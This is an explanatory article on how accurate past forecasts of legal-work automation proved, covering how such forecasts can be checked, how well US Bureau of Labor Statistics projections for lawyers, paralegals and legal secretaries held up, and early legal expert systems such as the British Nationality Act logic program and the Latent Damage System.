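# How Accurate Past Forecasts of Automating Legal Work Proved, and Why

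## What a forecast of legal automation claims, and how it can be checked

Legal automation is the use of machines, now almost always software, to do work that lawyers, judges and their staff would otherwise do. Around 1970, researchers began writing programs meant to reason about law. Search tools followed, then software that sorts evidence for lawsuits and, in the 2020s, chatbots that draft whole briefs. Each stage brought forecasts of what would come next, from scholars, consultants, software vendors, government statisticians and, lately, AI companies. Some predicted that machines would take over whole kinds of legal work, others estimated how many jobs would be lost, and a few expected very little change.

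Many of these forecasts are now old enough to check. Checking them is hard, partly because a sentence like "software will replace junior lawyers within ten years" combines several predictions, and because the United States has no agreed count of its lawyers, let alone of the people who work alongside them.

### Who does legal work

In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US agency that counts jobs, defines an occupation as "a set of activities or tasks that employees are paid to perform". A task is one kind of work within that set, such as reviewing documents or drafting a contract. Because machines take over tasks and statisticians count jobs by occupation, a forecaster of job losses has to estimate how automating tasks will affect the number of jobs in an occupation.

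Lawyers advise clients and represent them in disputes and deals. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Lawyers* profile lists tasks that include researching and interpreting the law, presenting facts in court, and preparing documents such as lawsuits, contracts and wills. About half work in the legal services industry, mostly at law firms. The others work for themselves, for companies as in-house counsel, or for governments as prosecutors, public defenders and advisers.

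Paralegals, also called legal assistants, support lawyers by gathering the facts of a case, organizing files, researching the law and drafting documents, according to the Bureau's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants*. O*NET OnLine's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants*, an entry in the Labor Department's database of occupations, includes "law associate", "legal analyst" and "legal clerk" among their job titles. Legal secretaries prepare summonses, motions and subpoenas and sometimes help with research, according to the Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*. Judges preside over hearings, read the parties' briefs, research the legal issues, decide cases and write up their reasons. The Bureau's *Judges and Hearing Officers* also covers hearing officers, who do similar work inside government agencies, for instance on workers' compensation claims.

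Contract reviewers are the hardest group to track in official statistics. They are usually lawyers whom a firm or staffing agency hires by the project to read the documents in a large case and mark the relevant ones. The Bureau's occupational tables don't list them separately. The Bureau classifies workers by their duties, whatever their job titles, and assigns a job that fits two occupations to the one that requires more skill. It therefore probably counts a reviewer with a law license as a lawyer, so there is no official count against which to check a forecast about reviewers alone.

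The descriptions of nearly all these occupations include research and drafting. Legal research software could save time for a judge, a lawyer or a paralegal, and that may not be the occupation the forecaster had in mind. A lawyer who drafts with software may give a secretary less typing while the number of lawyers stays the same.

### Four questions for every forecast

Most forecasts of legal automation contain some mixture of four claims, and each claim answers its own question:

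1. Can a machine do the task?
2. Will the machine come into wide use?
3. Will fewer people have the job?
4. By what date?

Each answer is marked right, wrong, not yet due, or too vague to mark. The same marks apply to forecasts that machines would *not* be able to do something, since underestimating machines is also an error.

A forecast that software can do a legal task, such as reviewing contracts, means little without specifying which contracts and whether the software must match a specialist or a first-year associate. Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could help with or perform. Technical potential is what a technology could do if everyone used it fully, regardless of cost, rules or professional habits. Neither term implies job losses, though newspapers often interpret them that way.

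Exposure also depends on how the analyst weighs the tasks. According to O*NET data reprinted in the Voorhees Center's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants*, paralegals prepare legal documents daily but organize exhibits and do other trial preparation only a few times a year. An analyst who weights these tasks by hours instead of counting them equally gets a different exposure figure for the same workers and software.

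Adoption is how widely and how deeply people use a technology in real work. One can be high while the other is low, as when every lawyer in a firm uses a program once a month or five specialists use it all day.

A forecast that an occupation or industry will have fewer jobs can mean fewer than today or fewer than there would have been without automation. Published employment figures can settle the first claim, but the second requires an estimate of how many jobs there would otherwise have been, and careful economists may disagree on that number. The Bureau's outlook for lawyers mentions price competition, automation and the outsourcing of routine work to cheaper providers, any of which could reduce the number of people a law firm employs. A prediction of job losses can therefore come true for reasons unrelated to software.

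A forecast's due date is the date by which the predicted event should have happened. Each of the other claims has its own due date, so a forecaster can be right that a machine would learn a task but wrong by fifteen years about when. A forecast without a specific date, such as one for "the coming years", can never be proved wrong. The Bureau sets a target year for its projections, and its *Projections Evaluations* page lists published reviews of those for 1995, 2000 and 2006, among others.

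A forecast can separate its claims about efficiency from its claims about employment. In its current outlook for paralegals, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects AI to make them more efficient at research and preparing documents, warns that this may reduce demand for them, and still projects almost no change in their number between 2024 and 2034. A critic can check the efficiency and headcount claims against different evidence, and one may prove correct even if the other does not.

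Suppose a consultant predicts in 2015 that by 2020 software will summarize commercial leases as accurately as a paralegal, that most large law firms will use it, and that those firms will employ a third fewer paralegals. The software arrives on time and passes a fair test, and most large firms adopt it. But summaries now cost a tenth as much, so clients who used to order them for their twenty biggest leases order them for all four hundred. Someone has to check the summaries, chase missing pages and answer the clients' questions, and the firms end 2020 with slightly more paralegals than they had in 2015. The consultant is right about the task and adoption but wrong about headcount because of a demand response, the extra legal work that clients ask for when it becomes cheaper or faster.

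### Counting the people

Four kinds of data can be used to measure headcount, and their totals differ by hundreds of thousands of people. The number of US lawyers was 1.32 million in the 2024 edition of a professional register, 1.15 million in a 2025 household survey, 865,000 in the Bureau's projections program for 2024, and 748,000 in its May 2024 employer survey (the last figure as relayed in LawFuel's *Legal Pay Watch*). Taking the starting number from the register and the final number from the employer survey would show a fall of more than 40% even if no lawyer had lost a job.

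Household surveys ask a sample of families who is working and at what. They are especially useful for law because they include the self-employed and the partners who own firms, but they sample few people in small occupations. The number of survey researchers employed in the United States in 2025 rounds to zero in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*. Paralegals are a bigger group, but the estimates still fluctuate. The household survey's count of full-time paralegals on a wage or salary, as reproduced by FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, rose by 27,000 in 2022 and fell by 17,000 in 2023. A forecaster who expected software to shrink the occupation gradually probably should not treat either change as evidence for or against the forecast.

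Employer surveys ask establishments how many people they employ in each occupation. The Bureau's survey samples about 1.1 million establishments, so it handles small occupations far better. But it leaves out the self-employed and the owners and partners of unincorporated firms. This matters more in law than in most trades, because partners are often a firm's most senior lawyers. If such a firm promotes ten associates to partner, the survey may record ten fewer lawyers. It also leaves out the federal courts, so the Bureau's profile of judges shows state and local governments employing 100 percent of judges and magistrates.

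The employer survey is also slow to show change. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages Technical Note*, the May 2025 estimates combine six rounds of answers collected since November 2022, and about a third of the establishments did not respond. The Bureau updates each employer's total staff, but the mix of occupations within that total is based partly on the older answers. If law firms had stopped hiring paralegals in early 2025, the May 2025 figures would have shown only part of the drop. The Bureau does not encourage using this survey for comparisons over time, but people often do because no other source is as detailed.

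Changes in the occupation codes make such comparisons less reliable. The employer survey used its own classification until 1998, switched to the federal one in 1999, and later adopted the 2010 and 2018 revisions, with transitional years that mixed old and new codes. Sometimes a code's name changes while its number stays the same. Code 43-6012 covered "Legal Secretaries" in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002*, and "Legal Secretaries and Administrative Assistants" by 2023, with an almost identical description of the work. It is hard to tell from the totals whether employers now report people under this code whom they would have put elsewhere in 2002.

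Occupational groupings can also mislead. Legal secretaries are classed under office and administrative support, so a total for "legal occupations" leaves out one of the groups that forecasters most often expect to shrink. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists court reporters, who make word-for-word records of trials, under legal occupations in its career handbook but under arts and media in its household survey table.

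Industry payroll data provide the quickest check, with a monthly count of employees in legal services. The count includes all law firm employees, even receptionists and programmers, but excludes people who work in a company's legal department or a prosecutor's office. It again leaves out partners. One annual series, FRED's *Employment for Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services*, adds unincorporated self-employed workers in legal services, but it begins in 1987, too late to check the earliest forecasts. Contract reviewers on a staffing agency's payroll generally count toward the agency's industry, so the legal figures might not show a collapse in their work.

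A rise in total industry employment can also hide a bad year for one group within it. Mehta points out in *Legal Hiring Is Up. Just Not for Everyone* that legal services employed 21,700 more people in July 2026 than a year earlier, while the largest law firms hired fewer of the 2025 graduates. A forecast about entry-level lawyers could therefore be right at the same time as a forecast about the whole industry is wrong, or the reverse.

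Professional registers go back furthest. The American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' organization, has counted lawyers since 1878 and now does so by asking the state licensing bodies. It counts licenses, so a lawyer who loses her job but keeps her license active stays in the total. Registers are therefore poor for detecting layoffs.

The American Bar Association's count of lawyers is also inconsistent across states and years. Its *2023-24 National Lawyer Population Survey* (2024) says that states share no uniform definition of a "resident" or an "active" lawyer. When a state sends no new figure, the ABA carries over the old one. For the 2020 edition, 32 of 57 jurisdictions sent nothing new, and Colorado's count stayed at exactly 22,802 for five editions in a row. The national total fell by about 23,000 in the 2020 edition because the District of Columbia stopped reporting lawyers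 with addresses in the wider metropolitan area, which cut its count from 56,135 to 27,743. The combined count for all other jurisdictions rose.

Other breaks in the counts go both up and down. According to the ABA Journal's *Lawyer population 15% higher than 10 years ago, new ABA data shows*, Oklahoma appeared to lose 13.2 percent of its lawyers in 2018 because its bar association stopped counting those over 70. The 2024 edition showed the District of Columbia down 36 percent over ten years, but the ABA Journal's *Number of US lawyers increases for first time since 2020* (2025) listed it among the places that had grown by more than 15 percent over a decade. Any check of the early forecasts has to rely on totals from before 1998, for which the ABA lists the specific source as unknown. Those totals include a 15.4 percent jump in 1980.

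The least bad way to check a forecast is to take the starting and final counts from the same data series, and to see whether the definition changed between them before attributing any difference to automation.

### Measuring adoption

No official series tracks how much legal work passes through software, so the evidence on adoption comes mainly from surveys by bar associations, consultants and the vendors who sell the tools. The most common problem with these surveys is the wording of the question. If a vendor asks whether anyone at a firm has used AI in the past year, the resulting "percent of firms using AI" counts a firm of five hundred lawyers where one associate tried it the same as a firm that runs every contract through the software.

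The unit in which a survey measures adoption matters as much as its wording. In the same month, the share of firms using a tool can differ greatly from the share of lawyers using it or the share of working hours in which it is used. Only the share of hours comes close to what a headcount forecast needs. People who answer a vendor's survey may be its own customers, and they are more likely than other lawyers to care about the subject. Some surveys also combine firms that plan to buy a tool with those that already have.

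Purchase records avoid the wording problem but have errors of their own. They overstate adoption because firms pay for licenses that few of their lawyers use. They also miss lawyers who paste clauses into a chatbot on a personal account.

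## The US government's job projections for legal occupations, 1984 to 2035

Unlike most other forecasters of legal work, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects a specific number for each occupation by a specific date, issues new projections on a regular schedule, and later publishes its own errors. Its projections cover two of the four questions to ask of any forecast: how many people will have the job, and by what date. The other two, what software can do and how widely offices will use it, enter only as assumptions.

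BLS avoids the word "forecast". Its *Employment Projections* (2026) describes the figures as what BLS would expect under certain assumptions, including full employment in the target year and technology that advances at its historical pace. But students, career counselors and state agencies use the figures to plan, so it seems fair to check them as forecasts.

### How BLS builds a projection

BLS works in six linked steps. It projects the labor force, the whole economy, the demand for each kind of product, the output of each industry, the number of jobs in each industry and, last, the number of jobs in each occupation. For the last step it uses each industry's staffing pattern, meaning the share of the industry's jobs that belongs to each occupation. The calculation is a sum over all industries:

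*jobs in an occupation = sum of (projected jobs in each industry × the occupation's projected share of that industry's jobs)*

Suppose law firms employ a million people, 350,000 of them lawyers. If the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) expects the industry to grow by 2% and lawyers' share of its jobs to fall from 35% to 34%, it projects 346,800 lawyers there, a small decline despite the industry's growth. It then repeats the calculation for banks, city governments and every other employer of lawyers. According to BLS, the legal services industry accounted for 51% of lawyers' jobs in 2024 but 74% of paralegals' jobs, so an error in projecting that industry affects the paralegal projection more.

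Automation and demand response affect different parts of this calculation. Software that lets a firm employ fewer paralegals lowers their share of its jobs, while extra work from clients raises the number of jobs in the industry. BLS can misjudge either, and if it misjudges both, the errors can offset each other and be harder to detect.

### The 1984 projection for 1995

The oldest test of these projections is also the cleanest, because occupation codes stayed nearly the same from 1984 to 1995. In *1995 BLS Projections* (1997), BLS economists Fullerton, Andreassen and Veneri could therefore compare projected and actual employment for closely matching occupations. They did not evaluate an earlier set of projections for 1995, because the codes had changed too much since 1982.

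| Occupation | 1984 | Projected for 1995 | Actual 1995 | Projection error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 527,000 | 722,000 | 645,000 | 11.8% too high |
| Paralegals | 54,000 | 105,000 | 110,000 | 3.9% too low |
| Stenographers | 172,000 | 101,000 | 105,000 | 3.3% too low |
| Secretaries (all kinds) | 3,050,000 | 3,369,000 | 3,403,000 | 1.0% too low |
| Typists and word processors | 922,000 | 954,000 | 662,000 | 44% too high |

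BLS projected that the number of paralegals would almost double, and it slightly more than doubled. That is remarkably accurate for such a small occupation, since the average error for occupations with fewer than 100,000 workers was about 29%. But Veneri, who wrote the part on occupations, recalculated each projection by replacing one of its two projected inputs at a time with the true figures. The paralegal figure was off by 20.7% with the true 1995 industry totals and the projected staffing patterns, and by 10.9% with the true staffing patterns and the projected industry totals. The errors in the two inputs must have pulled in opposite directions, so BLS was partly lucky.

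BLS expected 195,000 new jobs for lawyers, but the economy added about 118,000. The recalculation suggests that the main cause was BLS's assumption that employers would come to use more lawyers relative to other staff, which they mostly didn't. With the correct staffing patterns, the error would have been only 3.8%, compared with 9.5% with the correct industry totals.

Stenographers are the best example of a decline that BLS foresaw. It projected a fall of 41%, and the actual fall was 39%. (The printed table omits the minus sign from the actual change, but the counts beside it clearly show a decline.) The figures cover stenographers in every industry, so they are only indirect evidence about law offices.

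By contrast, BLS underestimated the loss of typists' jobs. Neal Rosenthal, who ran the projections office, wrote that in 1984 word-processing equipment clearly seemed likely to reduce the need for typists, and BLS lowered their projected share of jobs accordingly. But it still projected slight growth, and more than a quarter of the jobs disappeared.

The typists fit a wider pattern. BLS had projected growth for 215 of the 231 occupations in the evaluation that grew, but a decline for only 37 of the 117 that shrank. A BLS projection of stable employment is therefore less reassuring than it looks.

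### Projections from 2010 to 2016

BLS expected the number of lawyers to rise from 728,200 in 2010 to 801,800 in 2020, and the number of paralegals from 256,000 to 302,900, according to its table *Employment by occupation*. The pandemic began in 2020, and total US employment that year was 153.5 million, about ten million below the projection, which makes it a poor year for judging forecasts. By 2023 the country had 859,000 lawyers, 7% more than projected for 2020, and 366,200 paralegals, 21% more than projected.

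For paralegals, the 2014 projection can be checked against the actual count for its target year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected paralegal jobs to grow 8%, from 279,500 to about 302,000 by 2024. It counted 376,200 that year, a rise of 35%. In the same decade, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, two Oxford researchers, rated paralegals among the occupations most open to computerization.

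Part of the error came from BLS's forecast for the whole economy. BLS expected total employment to grow 6.5% between 2014 and 2024, but it grew 12.9% because the recoveries from the Great Recession and the pandemic were stronger than BLS had estimated. With the correct national total and its other assumptions unchanged, BLS would have projected roughly 320,000 paralegals, still more than 50,000 too few.

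BLS was more optimistic in 2016. It projected that the number of paralegals would grow 15% over ten years from 285,600, as reprinted in *Paralegal Studies*, a program page from Athens Tech, a Georgia college. That implies about 328,000 paralegals by 2026. BLS will not publish its 2026 count until 2027, but the 2024 count was already about 48,000 above that figure.

| Paralegal projection | Starting count | Projected growth | Projected count | Count in 2024 |
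|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–20 | 256,000 | 18% | 302,900 | 376,200 |
| 2014–24 | 279,500 | 8% | about 302,000 | 376,200 |
| 2016–26 | 285,600 | 15% | about 328,000 | 376,200 |
| 2023–33 | 366,200 | 1% | 370,500 | 376,200 |

Most of the growth in paralegal jobs is probably real, though the exact percentage is not very reliable. The count rose by about 80,000 between 2016 and 2023, but the occupation codes were revised in 2018, and BLS warns in its evaluations that such changes make projections for detailed occupations difficult to judge. Some employers may now report as paralegals people they once reported as legal secretaries. But the household survey, which uses a separate sample, gives a similar level. FRED's *Employed full time* series shows 361,000 full-time paralegals in 2021, 380,000 in 2024 and 378,000 in 2025. Reclassification would have to affect both surveys to explain the whole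 rise.

### The constant-share forecast

BLS has no independent occupational projections to compare with its own, because the others are derived from them. It therefore uses a deliberately simple benchmark, the constant-share forecast, which assumes that every occupation will keep its present share of all jobs and requires no judgment about technology, law or clients. If lawyers hold half a percent of jobs today, the forecast is that they will hold half a percent in ten years.

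BLS's latest *Occupational Projections Evaluation*, for 2014–24, shows that the constant-share forecast was slightly more accurate than BLS's own for the legal group. BLS missed the group's share of employment by 0.01 percentage points, and the constant-share forecast missed it by 0.00 after rounding. The 2012–22 edition shows the reverse, with errors of 0.01 for BLS and 0.02 for the constant share. One hundredth of a percentage point is about 17,000 jobs in an economy of 170 million, so neither result is much evidence of skill. Across the whole economy, BLS does better than the constant share. Its 2014–24 projections were closer in 475 detailed occupations, against 345 for the constant share.

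The constant-share forecast does well here because the legal group's share hardly moves. It was 0.85% of US jobs in 2010 and 0.83% in 2024. (The group leaves out legal secretaries.) The share of lawyers alone is even steadier. Dividing BLS's counts by total employment gives these figures:

| Share of all US jobs | 1984 | 1995 | 2010 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 0.49% | 0.50% | 0.51% | 0.51% |
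| Paralegals | 0.05% | 0.08% | 0.18% | 0.22% |

In 1984 BLS expected lawyers' share to reach 0.59% by 1995, and a forecast of no change would have been much more accurate. The same assumption would have been badly wrong for paralegals, whose share rose by about two-thirds in those eleven years, and for stenographers, whose share halved. (The category "paralegals" has since become "paralegals and legal assistants", so later shares may not be strictly comparable.) Assuming a constant share is therefore hard to improve on for lawyers but not for their support staff. Lawyers' share has been nearly flat for forty years. This doesn't prove that it will stay flat, but a forecaster who predicts a large fall in the number of lawyers needs to explain what has changed.

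### How BLS treats AI

BLS treats AI like any other technology, changing a projection only when its research gives a clear idea of the direction and size of the effect. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) explains this approach with two earlier cases.

The first concerns photographic process workers, who develop and print film. In 2004 their numbers had not yet begun to fall, but digital cameras were already replacing film ones, so BLS overrode the historical trend and projected a decline of 23.6% by 2014. BLS made no such adjustment for truck drivers in the 2010s, despite much talk of self-driving trucks, because it expected regulation and safety concerns to delay them. The number of heavy-truck drivers rose from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023.

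BLS presents both decisions as sound, and the one about truck drivers has held up well so far. The other was less accurate. BLS projected a 23.6% decline in photographic process workers, which would have left about 66,000 in 2014, but their number fell by two-thirds, to 28,800. As with the typists, BLS saw that a machine would reduce the work but greatly underestimated by how much.

Machovec and her colleagues expect AI to speed up legal document review, research and drafting, with the strongest effect on paralegals. They argue that lawyers will still have to check the output for errors, and that clients may prefer advice from a person. Lower costs may also let firms charge less. They wrote from information available in June 2024, and the legal software of late 2026 is considerably more capable. Lawyers still need to check its output, but it is unclear how many hours this takes, and the projection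 for lawyers partly depends on the answer.

The same article says that BLS's methods are not designed to capture extremely rapid technological change. By August 2026, BLS was saying more bluntly that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster than in the past. It also says that if AI raised productivity equally in every industry, it would project higher output but the same employment, because it assumes full employment in the target year. Uneven gains would move jobs between industries, but BLS says it has no data from which to estimate those gains. BLS can therefore project a decline in a particular occupation but not mass unemployment, so its national total is not evidence against a forecast that AI will cause mass unemployment.

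BLS now also publishes *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, separate from its projections, which rates every occupation's exposure to AI as low, moderate, high or very high. It combines three studies of what AI could do in theory with two based on records of how people use two AI assistants, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The categories are relative, so "very high" means only that an occupation ranks above most others, and the theoretical studies assume AI no better than that of mid-2023.

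### The projections for 2033, 2034 and 2035

| Occupation | 2023 | Projected 2033 | 2024 | Projected 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 859,000 | 903,300 | 864,800 | 900,700 |
| Paralegals | 366,200 | 370,500 | 376,200 | 376,800 |
| Legal secretaries | – | 5% decline | 156,300 | 147,300 |

The 2024 paralegal count was already above the level that BLS had projected for 2033. BLS responded in its next set of projections by raising the starting count and cutting expected growth to 0.2%, citing AI. It also became slightly more cautious about lawyers, giving a lower figure for 2034 than it had previously given for 2033.

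Of the three occupations, BLS expects only legal secretaries to decline in number. Vault, a careers publisher, attributes the 5% decline projected for 2023–33 to technology that has taken over much of their filing and document preparation. In its next set of projections, BLS put the decline at 5.8%, which ranks legal secretaries 733rd of 832 occupations by growth.

In its newest projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) expects total US employment to grow 3.5% from 2025 to 2035 and legal occupations to grow at about the same rate, with some 82,600 openings a year. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* says that legal services are among the areas where the agency concentrated its AI-related changes, and that it makes such adjustments conservatively.

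Most job openings come from people who retire or change occupations, though readers often mistake openings for growth. For 2024–34, BLS projected 39,300 openings a year for paralegals but only 600 additional jobs over the decade. If AI leads firms to leave those vacancies unfilled, the occupation could shrink quickly without layoffs.

An early result suggests that BLS has at least identified the right kind of occupation. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports that employment in 18 occupations BLS had flagged as exposed to AI fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while overall employment rose by 0.8%. Customer service representatives and certain types of secretaries had the largest losses.

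### Legal-services payrolls

The legal services industry employed 1,245,200 people in July 2026, according to a preliminary BLS estimate reported by FindLaw. Comparing this with the December 2025 figure of 1,208,100 that FRED's *All Employees, Legal Services* showed in January 2026 overstates growth, because BLS has since raised its 2025 figures by about 20,000. That revision accounts for more than half of the apparent gain of 37,000 jobs in seven months.

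Over a longer period the industry has grown slowly. According to annual US Bureau of Economic Analysis data in FRED's *Full-time and part-time employees* series, it had 1,058,000 employees in 1998, 1,196,000 in 2007 and 1,144,000 in 2009, after the financial crisis. The July 2026 payroll is only about 4% higher than the 2007 figure, although the two numbers come from different series. Total US employment grew by 13% between 2007 and 2024. Lawyers kept their share of all jobs from 2010 to 2024, so the slow growth probably reflects fewer support staff for each lawyer, more lawyers working outside law firms, or both. Payroll totals alone cannot separate these explanations.

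## Legal expert systems, 1970 to the early 1990s

The researchers who first tried to program legal reasoning wrote about what a computer could do with statutes and precedents. Unlike the Bureau of Labor Statistics, they rarely forecast how many lawyers there would be, and they mostly did not say when lawyers would use such programs. Their main result was the expert system, a program that applies hand-written rules taken from human experts. In the 1980s many people, especially in Britain, expected expert systems to become standard in law offices. They did not, though a closely related kind of program found millions of users outside law offices.

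### Speculation in the 1970s

The article that opened the field, *Some Speculation About Artificial Intelligence and Legal Reasoning* (1970), promised very little. In it, Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, and Thomas Headrick, a lawyer, urged lawyers and computer scientists to study the subject together. They thought the search tools of the time, which fetched documents containing a chosen word, helped only at the edges of a lawyer's work. Ideally, they wrote, a lawyer would want a system that produced legal arguments.

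They divided making an argument into four mental processes: linking the facts through rules to the result the client wants, deciding which facts matter, choosing between conflicting rules, and finding analogies. For each process, they looked for a program that did something similar in another field. Heuristic DENDRAL, which Buchanan had helped write, inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory data by generating candidates and rejecting those that did not fit. They thought a program might search possible legal arguments in much the same way. For analogies, they found little beyond a program that solved shape puzzles from intelligence tests.

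The article deliberately forecasts very little. Buchanan and Headrick called it "premature to state categorically" that computers would ever aid legal reasoning, and they ended with a list of possible outcomes. The system might "die of neglect", let ordinary people act as their own lawyers, or take over the routine work from which young lawyers learn. They gave no dates, and the list is too broad to be proved wrong. Their account of the obstacles was more definite and has held up better. They warned that lawyers would struggle to state the rules they follow, and that a formal encoding of the law would probably lose the useful ambiguity of English.

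Seven years later a law professor at Northwestern University asked a far more dramatic question. D'Amato (1977), in *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?*, assumed for the sake of argument that scholars had made the law completely determinable, so that the same facts always led to the same result. Researchers would record the relevant facts of every reported case along with the winner, +1 for the plaintiff and −1 for the defendant. Multiple regression, a statistical method that estimates how much weight each of many factors carries, would then score any new dispute:

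*score = (weight of fact 1 × fact 1) + (weight of fact 2 × fact 2) + …*

A positive score, such as 0.476, would mean that the plaintiff wins, and a negative score, such as −0.77, would mean that the defendant wins. A higher court could review close cases, those scoring between −0.05 and 0.05. D'Amato would have started with disputes over which court should hear a case and which state's law applies, because he thought people would rather have those settled quickly and cheaply than perfectly.

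The weights in this system come from past decisions rather than handwritten rules, so it is not an expert system. D'Amato contrasted it with TAXMAN, Thorne McCarty's program for one part of the tax code, which gave a yes or no answer on whether a corporate reorganization met the statutory conditions.

D'Amato wrote that computerized justice might bring "fewer judges, fewer courts, fewer attorneys", but he gave no date and called the two assumptions behind the idea bold. He was firmer about the limits, and did not foresee computers deciding many cases on their merits. He expected most of the effect before trial, when each side could type in the facts it hoped to prove and see who would win. Judges still decide the cases, and lawyers now use a great deal of software before trial, but none of it gives both sides one agreed answer. J. C. Smith, who directed a legal AI project at the University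 of British Columbia, later objected to the premise, writing that the old contrast between the rule of law and the rule of persons "seduces us into envisaging judges as reasoning machines".

### How a rule-based program reaches a conclusion

The best-known legal program of the 1980s came from Imperial College London. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) described how the team turned most of the 1981 act into Prolog, a programming language in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer searches for a proof.

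Section 1(1) of the Act covers people born in the United Kingdom after it came into force. They are British citizens if, when they were born, their father or mother was a citizen or had settled in the country. Slightly simplified, the formal version is a conclusion followed by its conditions. Person X becomes a citizen on date Y, under section 1(1), if:

- X's place of birth is the United Kingdom,
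- X's date of birth is Y,
- Y falls on or after January 1, 1983, and
- X has a qualifying parent on date Y.

Two more rules define a qualifying parent, one for citizens and one for settled residents.

A user begins with a question, such as whether Peter was a British citizen on January 16, 1984. The program works backward, finding a rule whose conclusion matches the question and treating that rule's conditions as new questions. It continues until it reaches something that no rule defines, then prompts the user. In the published example, the user enters Peter's date of birth, May 3, 1983, and confirms that he was born in the UK. The program then prompts for his father's name. If the user types "why", it displays the chain of rules that makes the father relevant.

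Peter's father is William, born in the UK in 1952. The user's further answers show that William held the older form of citizenship, with a right to live in Britain, on the day before the Act took effect, so he became a British citizen under another section. The user then confirms that Peter has never renounced or lost his citizenship, and the program concludes that Peter is a citizen under section 1(1). If the user types "how", the program shows the rules and facts behind that result.

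Encoding the Act took surprisingly little work. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of its 73 pages in July and August 1983 without expert legal help. The full set came to about 500 rules, and at the end of that year the team's small computer could run about 150 of them.

Sergot and colleagues never intended to build a working product, and they wrote that they had not addressed the much harder problem of simulating legal reasoning. COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, also treats the program as a proof of concept in its 2022 assessment, *The British Nationality Act as a logic program*.

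The program's most promising use may have been in helping to draft laws. The Act presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the UK has a qualifying parent unless someone shows otherwise. Writing this as a rule revealed that the Act makes no provision for the child to lose citizenship, as it should, if the parents later turn up and neither qualifies. The idea of using such programs to help write laws also came up in January 1984, when the team demonstrated theirs to the Home Office officials who had worked on the Act.

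### The Latent Damage System

Phillip Capper, a lawyer, and Richard Susskind, who had just finished an Oxford doctorate on AI and law, built a program for sale. In an interview in the American Arbitration Association's *Systems vs. Mindsets*, Susskind said that, as far as he knew, it was the first commercial AI system for lawyers anywhere.

Latent damage is damage that nobody notices at first, sometimes for years, such as a flaw in a building's foundations. It is hard to work out how long the owner then has to sue. Under the Latent Damage Act 1986, a negligence claim that doesn't involve personal injury must start within six years of the damage or three years of when the owner could reasonably have known about it, whichever ends later. No such claim can start more than fifteen years after the negligent act. Contract claims follow different rules, and court decisions complicate the rules for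 both kinds of claim.

A 1988 advertisement from the legal publisher Butterworths, *Latent Damage Law*, offered two floppy disks and a hardback book for £64.50. The program on the disks led the user through both the new statute and the case law. The statute ran to six dense pages, according to *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (Leith, 2010). Susskind has described the program as a hand-crafted decision tree with more than two million paths, according to *AI is about to completely change construction law*, by the law firm Fenwick Elliott.

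Most of the effort probably went into getting the knowledge out of a specialist. Sadri could work from a printed Act, but much of the law on latent damage lay in court decisions and in an expert's sense of how they fit together. The book's contents, listed in a bookseller's record, Wildys' *Latent Damage Law*, include the early meetings between the expert and the "knowledge engineer", the person who turns expertise into rules, then acquiring and representing that expertise, and who is liable if the program is wrong.

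The attraction for a lawyer was answering a series of questions instead of reading all the cases. Butterworths did not estimate the time saved, but the publisher forecast that expert systems would become "a vital element in legal practice" because, it wrote, they could handle informal judgment as well as fixed rules.

In *The Future of Law*, Susskind (1996) recalled thinking in the mid-1980s that widespread use of expert systems in law was "just around the corner". He wrote that it had "turned out to be a rather larger corner" for technical, commercial and cultural reasons. This is the nearest thing to a dated forecast from any of the builders. Although it comes from memory, it is probably reliable, because people seldom falsely claim to have made a mistaken prediction.

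### Why lawyers did not use them

Philip Leith began a doctorate on expert systems around 1981, but turned against them and became their most persistent critic. His main charge is that the builders concentrated on the machine and never found out what its users needed. He points to MYCIN, a medical program that chose antibiotics well in the laboratory but went unused on hospital wards. His legal example is CASE, a program meant to guide the sentencing decisions of magistrates, who try minor crimes in England. Its designer, David Bainbridge, argued in 1990 that it would free magistrates from having to remember the legal authorities. CASE never got past the demonstration stage.

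Leith and John Morison also interviewed barristers, the lawyers who argue cases in court. The barristers valued knowing how to get things done in court more than knowing the legal rules, and they thought the outcome usually depended on the judge. Expert systems supplied the rules, which worried the barristers least.

The programs' narrow scope made them harder to sell. An ordinary solicitor might see a latent damage case every few years, and a specialist already knew the law. Lawyers who bill by the hour also gain little from finishing sooner. The £64.50 price can hardly have been the obstacle. People who couldn't afford a lawyer had the most to gain, but according to Leith, sellers soon shied away from the public because they feared liability for bad advice.

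Keeping the rules correct was harder than writing them. In the Nationality Act program, Sergot and colleagues first treated being someone's parent as a fixed fact. Then they reached section 47, under which a child born outside marriage becomes legitimate if the parents later marry. Whether a man counted as a parent now depended on the date, and the team had to revise every rule that mentioned a parent. They wrote that once there were hundreds of rules, whether a change was easy was "largely a matter of luck". They were working on a single statute that no court had yet interpreted. A commercial product would have needed the same care each time Parliament or a judge changed the law.

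Some words in statutes cannot be encoded. The Nationality Act requires "good character" and sufficient knowledge of English for some routes to citizenship. The program assumed that the applicant met such conditions and included them in its answer, so that someone would be a citizen if they were of good character. This made the assumptions clear, but left the user to judge the difficult conditions, which may have been what they wanted help with.

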